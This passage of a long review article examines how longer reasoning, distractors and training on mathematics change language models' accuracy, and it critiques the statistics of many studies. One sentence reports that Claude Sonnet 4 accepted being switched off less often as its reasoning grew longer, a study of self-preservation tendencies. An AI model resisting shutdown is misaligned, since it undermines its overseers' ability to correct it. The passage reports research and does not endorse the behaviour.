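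The same three models also took nine tests from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one, the model must treat π as 462. Longer thinking mostly helped or made no difference. On a test of whether models follow an instruction instead of completing a well-known phrase, Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, but longer reasoning didn't lower its score further.

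Switching thinking on can also help Opus 4, the model that long thinking misled about fruit. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested it on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Thinking raised its accuracy from 95.4% to 97.9%, correcting 33 wrong answers and introducing 7 new errors. The whole gain came from logical reasoning questions, while accuracy on reading comprehension stayed the same. The experiment only switched thinking on and off, so it doesn't rule out some harm from longer thinking on the same questions.

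On questions about a model's own future, the share of answers accepting being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as reasoning grew longer, but rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

### Distractors thousands of tokens long

No one seems to have published a rerun of the counting questions on models from late 2026. The closest follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), tested seven reasoning models from 2025. It placed distractors before 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests. The distractors were random documents, unrelated chats, or text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Most were over 12,000 tokens long, while those of Gema and colleagues were a sentence or a snippet of code.

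Most models did worst with the lookalike text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, and that of a distilled Llama 8B model fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The Llama result is the source of the paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%. That drop is so large largely because the paper uses the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest score, and the Llama model fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one test of tool use. With an ordinary average, its overall score falls from about 48 to 27, a drop of about 45%.

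Lee and colleagues then ranked five answers per question by length, as Gema and colleagues had done. Without distractors, longer answers were worse on two tests and better on two others. With lookalike distractors, longer answers were worse on every test and for every model. The researchers conclude that distractors make extra reasoning harmful. But this ranking, like the earlier one, doesn't show that length caused the errors. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models used and the more often they were wrong, so a confusing distractor could cause both the longer answer and the error.

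Lee and colleagues also measured the attention of a small Qwen3 model on the counting questions themselves. When the model answered wrongly, it had attended much more to the distractor. This is consistent with distraction causing the mistake, but the extra attention could also be a result of the mistake, because a model must attend to the 13 to multiply it by 2.

Reinforcement learning can reduce the damage even when it rewards only correct answers, provided that the training problems contain distractors. Lee and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on such problems. One version rewarded only correct answers, and another also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt in its reasoning. With lookalike text, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with the answer-only reward and to 33.4 with the extra one. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rose from 41.6 to 42.3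 and 44.4, respectively. The answer-only reward produced most of the smaller model's gain, although Lee and colleagues describe it as insufficient.

When a prompt contains distracting instructions, turning on thinking helps some models and hurts others. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), it made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters do worse. It helped three other Qwen3 models that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for each token. The smallest of these three has 30 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the difference.

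### Misleading images

Pictures can also mislead models. For *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 images, most chosen because they are deceptive, such as optical illusions and impossible animals. People wrote three multiple-choice questions for each image. The first asks about something plainly visible, the second adds a misleading hint, and the third builds an argument on a false premise. One question of the third kind states that horses have evolved for 60 million years and are now as intelligent as a five-year-old child, and asks whether they can therefore play the accordion sitting down.

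Across more than 50 models, average accuracy was 81.9% on the first kind of question, 55.4% on the second and 45.0% on the third. These averages include ordinary chat models, so misleading questions are a problem for models of every kind. To find out whether reasoning models suffer more, Fang and colleagues compared three of them with their chat counterparts. They measured how strongly a model prefers the right option:

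advantage = (score of right option − score of best wrong option) / (highest score − lowest score)

The network assigns a score to each of the four options, and the advantage runs from −1 to 1. Between the first and second questions, the advantage fell by 0.89 for QVQ-72B, 0.71 for a 7B Mulberry model and 0.53 for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking. It generally fell less for the chat versions.

Fang and colleagues argue that this happens because a reasoning model settles on one interpretation of the picture early and elaborates on it, while a chat model considers several. If so, reasoning models should be overconfident, and the researchers found that they were less well calibrated. The expected calibration error was 0.325 for QVQ-72B and 0.188 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which they treat as its chat counterpart. But according to the paper's list of models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B came out a month after QVQ-72B, so QVQ-72B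 can't have been trained from it. Differences other than reasoning training could therefore account for some of the gap.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues told five chat models to reason step by step, without changing their weights. Accuracy fell in all five, by 2.8 to 8.3 points, so writing out reasoning can reduce accuracy on these questions even without any reasoning training. The result doesn't establish that early commitment to one interpretation is the cause, as proposed, because step-by-step reasoning could fail for other reasons. Although the paper calls its finding an inverse scaling law, these experiments compare different models and different prompts. Gema and colleagues, by contrast, varied how long the same reasoning model thought.

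*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* introduces a measure of how accurately a model perceives an image as its reasoning gets longer. It reports that longer chains of thought rely less on what the image shows and more on what usually goes together in text, and that the model's attention to the image falls. Some of that fall is unavoidable, as it was with the formatting rules that Li and colleagues studied.

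## Overthinking on easy and short tasks

Models can also think too long about ordinary questions that contain no planted distractors. Researchers call this overthinking, a term that covers two problems. A model may keep reasoning after it has found the right answer, which wastes time and money but doesn't change the answer. It may also reason further and replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

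Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave the standard example of wasted tokens in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached the answer after 39 tokens, then solved the problem twelve more times, bringing in subtraction, binary and Roman numerals, and used 901 tokens in all. On average, reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models.

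QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly on three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained the right answer, its first solution was correct in more than 92% of cases. Both models wrote slightly more solutions for the easiest set than for the hardest.

The extra tokens did not visibly reduce accuracy. On primary-school problems, QwQ averaged 742 tokens and got 96.9% right, while R1 averaged 845 and got 97.1% right. Two ordinary models scored 95.6% and 96.3% with about 170 and 210 tokens. Training QwQ on its own correct answers, with the redundant solutions removed, cut its token use on MATH-500 by 48.6% without making it less accurate.

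Later measurements found overthinking in other models too. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models gave a trial answer when prompted after each step of their reasoning. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. These figures somewhat overstate the waste, because they include cases in which a model switched to a different answer and then returned to the first. Thinking has little to add on simple questions. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that did no thinking scored between 81% and 97% on them.

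### Forcing an answer partway through

To test whether longer thinking reduces accuracy, researchers stop a chain of thought at successive points, make the model answer from what it has written so far, and see where accuracy peaks. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 963 questions to six open models and sampled 16 chains of thought per question. They cut each chain into steps of about 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at every cut point, including the point before any thinking.

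Let *L*(*k*) be the number of thinking tokens up to step *k*, *P*(*k*) the share of the 16 answers that are right there, and *n* the last step. Let *m* be the earliest step at which *P* reaches its highest value. Then

overthinking ratio = 1 − *L*(*m*) / *L*(*n*)

accuracy degradation = *P*(*m*) − *P*(*n*)

If accuracy peaks at 14 of 16 correct answers after 3,000 tokens and falls to 12 of 16 by the end of the chain, at 8,000 tokens, the ratio is 62.5% (5,000/8,000) and the degradation is 12.5 percentage points. The table gives averages over the six models.

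| Test | Right with no thinking | Right with full thinking | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

A model that wastes many tokens doesn't necessarily lose much accuracy. Across models, the ratio ranged from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the degradation ranged from 5.64 to 13.40 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the smallest degradation despite its high ratio. Similarly, MATH-500, the easiest test, had the most excess length and the smallest loss.

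The ratio overstates waste in two ways. If all of a chain's forced answers are wrong, *P* is zero throughout, so its earliest maximum is at the start and the whole chain counts as excess. Guan and colleagues also allowed each forced answer up to 4,096 tokens, so a model could keep reasoning in its answer without those tokens counting as thinking.

The measured degradation is biased upward, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of 20 stopping points. With 16 answers sampled at each point, the highest estimate will average about 73%, so the measured degradation will average about 23 points even though the true accuracy never changed. The bias is smaller when a model nearly always gives the same answer at a given point, as it often does on easy problems.

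Guan and colleagues do not correct for this, and their confidence intervals do not include it. But they recalculated the average degradation with fewer answers per data point, and it was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. These figures lie almost exactly on the curve 7.0 + 8.15/√*N*, where *N* is the number of answers. If that trend continued with more answers, the degradation would level off near 7 points, so noise accounts for perhaps two of the nine points measured with 16 answers.

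Much of the remaining gain depends on hindsight. Full thinking averaged 72.3% accuracy across the tests. Using the answer key to choose the best token limit for each question would raise this to about 76%, and using it to choose the best stopping point for each reasoning chain would raise it to about 81%. The last method counts a chain as correct if it reaches the right answer at any point. On GPQA, where every question has four options, a model that keeps changing its answer will often reach the right one by luck.

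### One right answer along the way

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of overthinking after a model has reached the right answer: verbose overthinking, where it still ends with that answer, and harmful overthinking, where it ends with a wrong one. They cut each chain of reasoning at every line break and appended a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer", which made the model answer immediately. They counted a case as harmful if the model answered correctly at any cut but its final answer was wrong.

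On GPQA, Qwen3 got 37.0% right with no thinking and 55.8% with its normal thinking. It would have scored 77.9% if it had stopped each time at the first right answer. The 22.1-point gap between the last two scores is by definition the rate of harmful overthinking, so that rate and the 77.9% score are not separate pieces of evidence. Lucky guesses could also greatly inflate both. Qwen3's chains had about 125 cuts on average, and a model that guessed at random at only ten of them would hit the right option at least once 94% of the time.

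Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation using tests with images. Of the questions that a model solved at some point, harm occurred on 24% of those with free-form answers and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. Lucky guessing alone would produce the opposite pattern, although the two formats contain different questions. Some cases are clearly real losses. For example, a model asked about a food web correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

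### Second thoughts on hard problems

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of a model's reasoning, from 500 to 16,000 tokens, by adding "Wait" to extend it or by cutting it off. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. That fall, which they call significant, amounts to about half a problem. On GPQA, accuracy fell 2.5 points from its peak, or five questions out of 198.

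Their count of changed answers is also doubtful. They report that beyond 7,000 tokens, the model gave up right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. Accuracy should then have fallen after 8,000 tokens, but it rose from 53.8% at 8,000 to 54.9% at 16,000.

The researchers then let the same model determine when to stop reasoning. Of 560 reasoning chains, 312 ran past 8,000 tokens, and 221 of those (71%) contained second thoughts such as "let me reconsider". Answers from the chains with second thoughts were 12% less accurate than those from the other long chains, which the researchers treat as further evidence of overthinking. But long chains tend to come from hard questions, and about 78% of the long chains here were for problems from the two hardest levels, which make up just over half of MATH-500.

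Difficulty alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose, with invented rates, that second thoughts have no effect on accuracy:

| Long chains | Number | With second thoughts | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 243 | 197 (81%) | 42% |
| Easier problems | 69 | 24 (35%) | 73% |

The 221 chains with second thoughts are then right 45% of the time, and the other 91 are right 57% of the time. The chains with second thoughts do worse only because most of them are on hard problems.

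*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* reports that even among answers to the same question, those with less reviewing were generally more accurate, though Claude was an exception. The share of failed steps predicted errors more consistently than length or reviewing, which again suggests that mistakes often come before the extra length and reviewing.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, came closest to measuring the effect of continuing to reason after reaching a right answer. They took every chain of thought in which a distilled 1.5B model was right when forced to answer within its first 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the chain ended. They then let the model continue four times from each of the 379 points where it gave those answers. On average, it lost the right answer in 3.6% of continuations (95% interval 2.2% to 5.2%), and at 348 of the points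 it never did. Some of the starting answers may have been lucky guesses, so even 3.6% could be too high.

They also explain why accuracy often appears to fall as chains get longer. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, average accuracy among the chains still running at each point fell by 8.3 points, although the chains that ran throughout became 8.5 points more accurate. Chains that finish early are mostly right, so losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. The improvement within chains appeared in all six models they tested, on two sets of mathematics problems, although it was not statistically clear in the one run with a 16,384-token limit.

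This explains why accuracy falls when models choose how long to reason, but longer reasoning may still reduce accuracy when someone forces a model to continue, as Gema and colleagues did with the counting questions.

An answer forced partway through a chain of reasoning can also differ from the one the model would reach if it continued. Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a wrong answer into 90 chains, worded as the model's own correction. The model was right 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost as often as without the insertion.

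The real loss on mathematics seems small. With perfect stopping, Zhou, Rong and Lin's 1.5B and 7B models would gain 1.8 and 2.5 points, close to the 2.8 points Guan and colleagues measured for the 7B model on MATH-500. The larger losses on science and programming are less certain because nobody has repeated the blind continuation test on those subjects.

### Backtracking over the capital of Greece

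Some errors come from using a style of reasoning that doesn't suit the question. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which either go straight through the steps (linear reasoning) or stop to check and reconsider (backtracking). The first word largely determines which style follows, with "Okay" leading to backtracking and "To" to linear reasoning.

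On questions about capitals, the models did better with short, linear reasoning, but by default they tended to backtrack. For example, a 1.5B model asked for the capital of Greece correctly answered Athens when its response began with "The". When the response began with "Okay", the model went back and forth for several paragraphs before answering Thessaloniki.

More careful reasoning helped with arithmetic in base 7, however. By default, an 8B model added 66 and 50 in a few linear steps, dropped a digit and answered 116. When made to start its response with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, checked the result both ways and correctly answered 146. Forcing this style of reasoning raised accuracy on such problems by up to 60%.

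Because the researchers chose the first word, question difficulty can't explain these differences. They attribute the models' poor choices of style to the training data, which mixes linear examples from DeepSeek-V3 with backtracking ones from R1 without showing why one style suits a problem. The models may therefore have learned to pick a style from superficial cues. The models are small and learned by imitation, so the result may not hold for models trained with reinforcement learning.

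### Catching unsafe messages with few false alarms

In a classification task, the whole answer may be one word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this kind of task with thinking on and off. Thinking generally raised accuracy, by up to 11.1% in fine-tuned models. But a service that screens millions of messages must avoid blocking many harmless ones, so the researchers also measured recall, the share of unsafe messages caught, with false alarms held to 1% of harmless messages. A version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for this task caught 40.0% of unsafe messages without thinking and 13.8% with it.

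The reason is overconfidence. The model estimates the probability that each message is unsafe, and the operator blocks messages above a chosen threshold. Thinking pushes most of these probabilities close to 0% or 100%, even when they are wrong. In one case, the probability for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Suppose a service allows ten false alarms per 1,000 harmless messages, but thinking gives 30 of those 1,000 messages a probability of 99%. To stay within its limit, the service must stop blocking messages at 99%, which also lets through every unsafe message rated 99% or lower.

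Much of the reported gap in recall came from the fine-tuning, which lowered recall with thinking by 15.7% and raised recall without thinking by 8.2%. If these are percentage points, the original model's recall was about 30% with thinking and 32% without. But the effect does not depend on the fine-tuning. QwQ-32B, which did not have it, had a recall of 16.8% with thinking and 30.6% without.

Thinking helped when it produced few false alarms to begin with. On CovidQA, which tests whether a model can detect answers that a source doesn't support, QwQ-32B's recall at the same 1% limit was 70.6% with thinking and 26.6% without. Averaging the probabilities from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%, and on the other hallucination tests the average generally matched or beat the better mode. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped. On one set of chat messages,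 this raised QwQ-32B's recall with thinking from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the model still did better without thinking.

### What early stopping and choosing a mode recover

Early stopping mainly saves tokens. An ideal rule with access to the right answers would have cut the token use of Zhou, Rong and Lin's 1.5B model from 2,808 to 1,713 and raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1%. Real rules have to rely on signs such as an answer that stays the same at several checkpoints. Of the 44 versions they tried on this model, every one that saved tokens lowered accuracy, by between 0.9 and 45.5 points.

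Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. The reasoning chains became about half as long, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The paper also reports that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, but these figures don't fit its definition. A question can be newly harmed only if the full chain would have got it right, so the rate can't rise by more than the 2.2-point fall in accuracy.

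*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared ten methods for ending reasoning early, using five models and eight benchmarks. No method was consistently best, and the methods did worst on programming and factual questions. Models sometimes kept reasoning in the answer after a method had ended their thinking. When the researchers stopped the reasoning at random points, answers changed between right and wrong more often than sampling noise alone would explain.

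Choosing in advance whether to think recovers even less accuracy on hard tests. In the data from Guan and colleagues, a perfect choice between full thinking and none for each question would raise average accuracy from 72.3% to about 73%, or could match the accuracy of full thinking with 71.4% of the tokens. The one published method of this kind that they tested did worse than the perfect choice. Among the image models, DualMind-VLM, which was trained to decide when to reason, was almost as accurate as VL-Rethinker (66.3% against 66.6%) with reasoning chains about half as long.

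## Training on mathematics alone and testing everything else

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how mathematics training affects a model's other abilities. They trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks before and after. The models were Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google. The researchers trained each for 200 steps with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each original model on 40,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B.

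The table gives scores in percent and groups the tests by how reinforcement learning (RL) affected the two models.

| Effect of RL | Test | Qwen3: before | RL | SFT | Gemma 3: before | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rose | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Both rose | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| Both rose | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
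| Opposite | CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| Opposite | DELTA (programming) | 11.4 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Opposite | GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Opposite | Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| Opposite | ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| Opposite | HEAD-QA (medical exams) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
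| Opposite | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| Opposite | ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Both fell | IFEval (instructions about form) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| Both fell | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| Both fell | WildJailbreak (refusals) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 3.9 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 6.2 |
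| Both fell | WildGuardTest (refusals) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the same training moved the two models in opposite directions. Some of these reversals mean little. Qwen's score on DELTA changed by 0.2 points, and neither model's score on HEAD-QA changed by a full point. ToolUse probably has only 97 requests, since every score is a multiple of 1/97, and Qwen got eight fewer right after training while Gemma got nine more. Gemma's loss on GPQA shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4 in a separate experiment, in which Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each question. But the reversal on CodeContests appeared again in that experiment, and the ones on ACPBench and MC-TACO are large.

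Both models scored lower on instruction following, spotting false answers and refusing harmful requests. Qwen's 6.6-point drop on IFEval is more than two standard errors, while Gemma's 1.2-point drop could easily be chance.

The starting points may explain the difference in results as much as the model families do. A pretrained model can gain on many tests just by learning to answer in the expected form and then stop, which a chat model already does. CoQA scores answers by their overlap with a short reference answer, so most of Qwen's jump from 11.8 to 53.6 probably came from learning this. On the other 13 tests, Qwen gained an average of 0.5 points and Gemma lost an average of 1.1.

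None of the 18 tests measures recall of bare facts as SimpleQA does. HEAD-QA comes closest, but it only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, and the model writes no answer. Its HEAD-QA scores barely changed with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the weights retained the medical knowledge.

HaluEval scores are as hard to interpret here as they were in Li and Ng's experiment. This version asks the model to answer "Yes" or "No" on whether an answer contains false information. Qwen scored 35.8% before training, well below chance, which again suggests that many outputs were unusable. But some errors are real mistakes. In one printed example, the background text dates *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s, and the answer to be judged says that *First for Women* started first. The original Qwen model correctly flagged the answer as false, but the trained model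 accepted it.

The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.0% on Science but beat every other version on GPQA, which is also a science test, so the zeros in the fine-tuning columns also can't simply reflect lost knowledge. Science cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, while GPQA allowed 32,768, so the model probably reached the limit on Science before it finished reasoning.

### Picking a strategy and carrying it out

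Cheng and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategy a model picks rather than how well it carries one out. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and sampled 16 responses per question from Qwen before and after training. They used GPT-5.6-Luna to describe the strategy in each response and group the responses that shared one. Simplifying an expression and checking every case count as different strategies, but responses that differ only in notation or an arithmetic error share a strategy.

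The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78). For example, one programming question asks for the smallest difference between two elements of a list whose positions are at least a given distance apart. Before training, eight of the 16 responses used binary search on a sorted list, six compared all pairs and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 used binary search.

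Training also seemed to introduce new strategies, since 12.7% of the trained model's responses used one that was absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. But a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. A second batch of 16 responses from the original model would have shown how many "new" strategies appear without training. Qwen improved on all six benchmarks, so these counts aren't direct evidence about its losses in instruction following or refusals.

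The theory that accompanies these counts describes what happens to a new question. Every training problem counts in proportion to its similarity to that question, as the model represents the two. A strategy's support is the total similarity of the training problems it can solve. In the limit, only the strategies with the highest support survive, and they keep their original proportions. If *P*₀ is the original model's probability on the new question, then

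*P*(valid after training) = *P*₀(favoured and valid) / *P*₀(favoured)

where "valid" strategies can solve the new question and "favoured" ones are those that survive.

Suppose a model answers a factual question by recalling the answer with probability 0.5, deriving it with probability 0.3 and searching through candidates with probability 0.2. Assume that recall and search always succeed here and derivation always fails, so the model starts with a success rate of 0.7. If mathematics training leaves only derivation and search, in the same proportions, the rate falls to 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4. If it leaves only recall and search, the rate rises to 0.7/0.7 = 1. If it leaves only derivation, the rate falls to zero.

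The same training can help another model. The example can be extended with a fourth strategy, blind guessing, which never works and which the first model almost never uses. A second model guesses with probability 0.5, searches with probability 0.3, and recalls or derives with probability 0.1 each, so its initial success rate is 0.4. Training that favours derivation and search raises this to 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75, because it removes more guessing than recall. Cheng and colleagues can therefore account for Qwen and Gemma moving in opposite directions.

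### What the proof assumes

The proof replaces the language model with two simple classifiers, one that picks a strategy and one that picks an answer. Both use an internal representation that training can't change. All problems share one finite list of strategies, and every strategy has some probability from the start, so training can make a rare strategy more likely but can't add a new one.

The proof also assumes that the representations of different training problems don't overlap, so the model can fit each one separately. Cheng and colleagues say a weaker condition, linear independence, would be enough. The proof further assumes that the model can learn the right answer to every training problem with any valid strategy, and that training runs to its end point with a penalty for drift that approaches zero without reaching it. Without that penalty, the model would collapse onto the valid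 strategies to which it initially gave the highest probability.

The theory's last assumption is that training does not change how well the model carries out each strategy on the new question. This assumption is used to turn the chance of a valid strategy into the chance of a right answer. It also builds into the theory the claim that the choice of strategy matters more than skill. Cheng and colleagues could have tested this on the 240 questions by comparing how often the same strategy succeeds on the same question before and after training, but they report only how often the model uses each strategy.

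The limit is also more extreme than any real training run. In the limit, two strategies can both remain only if their support is exactly equal, for instance because they solve the same training problems. Otherwise only one remains, and success on any question goes to one or zero. Qwen, by contrast, still used 2.66 strategies per question after 200 steps, and its mathematics scores kept rising when the researchers trained it for another 150 steps.

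Nobody has measured which strategies the training favours on IFEval or HaluEval, so the formula could explain a gain or a loss there equally well after the fact. One published failure looks like a problem with stopping rather than a bad choice of strategy. Given a ToolUse prompt for five facts about axolotls, both versions of Qwen began with the same correct call. The trained version then asked for the tool's output, made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, which the grader marked wrong. This differs from the failure Yin and colleagues found after similar training, where models invented tools.

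The theory is better at explaining why reinforcement learning can either reduce or increase the share of problems a model solves in repeated attempts. It raised Qwen's one-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.0% to 87.1%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 97.8% to 96.6%. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, one-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. Training that suppresses some rare strategies and promotes others would produce both results. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) also follows individual problems through training, and finds that adding replay to GRPO better preserves the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts.

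### The same problems with a better result

Cheng and colleagues took their problems from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), in which Huan, Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on them and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In the earlier experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores on every test outside mathematics, while fine-tuning severely lowered scores on several. The table compares the two teams' reinforcement learning runs.

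| Test | Huan and colleagues, 140 steps | Cheng and colleagues, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| CoQA | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

Scores on IFEval and HaluEval, the two tests closest to instruction following and factual accuracy, moved in opposite directions in the two papers, even though both trained the same model on problems from the same source. More training on mathematics doesn't obviously explain the losses, because the model whose scores fell gained far less on the AIME. The original model's score on ACPBench differs by more than 40 points between the papers, so the two teams must have prompted or graded it differently. A change of five or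 six points in either direction on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence about mathematics training in general.

Huan and colleagues sum up their results in a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the original score, so tests with low starting scores dominate the index. On four tests that need little reasoning (CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval), the model trained with reinforcement learning has an index of 29.3. CoQA alone accounts for 88% of that, and without it the index would be about 4.6. Dividing by the gain in mathematics also distorts the index. A model trained to imitate solutions with long thinking lost an average of 65% of its score on the four tests and has an index of −41.2. A model trained to imitate solutions without thinking lost only 45%,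 but its index is −250.2 because its gain in mathematics was much smaller.

The researchers calculated the same index for released models. All nine models trained by fine-tuning got worse on the tests that need little reasoning, and five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved. This comparison has the same flaw as the one by Yao and colleagues. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as chat models, which have more ability to lose, while all six reinforcement learning models began as pretrained models. One matched pair avoids this problem because both versions of General-Reasoner started from the pretrained Qwen3-14B. Its index is 38.9 with reinforcement learning and −56.6 with fine-tuning.

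### Learning from one's own answers

Fine-tuning did more damage than reinforcement learning in both experiments, and other researchers have found the same gap. *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes it to how far training moves a model's output on the new task from what the original model would have written. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. In the runs by Huan and colleagues, the KL divergence on IFEval prompts was 0.283 after fine-tuning without thinking and 0.019 after reinforcement learning.

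In one of their examples, a user asks for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. Only 14 tokens in the reinforcement-learning model's reply ranked differently in the original model's predictions, compared with 158 in the fine-tuned model's reply. Many of those 158 were "Wait", "Alternatively" and other words from the reasoning that model had copied.

Reinforcement learning might cause less drift because the model learns from its own answers, or because it also learns from wrong ones. *RL's Razor* tests these explanations using methods with only one of the two features. Methods that used the model's own answers reached the same performance on the new task with much less drift, whether or not they used wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fine-tuning instead draws its samples from a target, which may be far from anything the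 model would write.

*RL's Razor* makes a fairer comparison than Cheng and colleagues do because, as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) notes, it compares the methods when they have learned equally well. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model gained 48.7 points on AIME 2024 with fine-tuning and 18.8 with reinforcement learning, so part of the fine-tuned model's larger loss on other tasks may come from having learned more. Drift also predicts such losses imperfectly. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.52 between the two, so drift accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

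Some of the harm from fine-tuning may be temporary. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance in other domains first falls and then recovers as fine-tuning continues, so a model tested early can look worse than it would later. Both Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues stopped fine-tuning after one and a half passes through the data.

Reinforcement learning can leave a model's refusal rate unchanged. In *CFA* (2026), the 3B chat version of Qwen2.5 refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both before and after GRPO on GSM8K. Gemma, also a chat model, lost only one or two points on the refusal tests, while the pretrained Qwen3 lost about eight. *CFA* finds more forgetting when the new task contradicts something the model already does. Training on arithmetic with redefined operators cut accuracy on GSM8K from 25.5% to 13.8%, and training on questions whose answer was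 always "D" strongly biased the model's answers on another multiple-choice test.

### Which skills and subjects gain

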